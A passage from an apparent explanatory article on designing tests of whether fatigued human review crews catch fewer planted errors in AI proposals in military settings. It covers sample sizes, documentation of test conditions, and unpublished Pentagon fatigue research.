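A test like this would be large but possible. To reliably detect a fall from 80 to 60 per cent in the share of errors caught, testers need roughly 80 planted errors in each condition. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, each condition needs 1,600 proposals, or 200 for each of eight crews. A crew that reviews 60 an hour would finish its 200 in less than three and a half hours. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent would take about 290 errors per condition, and 12 hours of work per crew. These figures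 treat every error as independent, but errors within one crew will resemble each other, so adding crews would be better than lengthening sessions. Testers could use the same design to check whether a nap, a cap or a second reviewer brings the depleted crew back towards 80 per cent.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also want every military AI system to come with a document that lists the conditions in which it has passed its tests, its known failures and the uses it is not fit for. The test conditions could include crew size and hours of sleep. A buyer would then know, for example, that a system had passed with 12 rested reviewers but had not been tested with eight tired ones.

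None of the published military experiments compares real crews in all four conditions. The sonar operators worked alone, the artillery teams had no automated adviser, and Walters and French used simulated operators.

A fuller test may exist in the Pentagon's research. GAO counted nearly 130 fatigue projects in the American services between 2017 and 2023, including 48 with wearable devices, many of them using the same technology. The Pentagon promised to publish a complete list by May 2026, but in January GAO still listed its recommendation for one as open. Militaries have a reason to keep such results secret, because an enemy could use them to choose when to attack. But they could withhold the software's error rate, as the sonar researchers did, and still publish how many more planted errors the tired crews missed.
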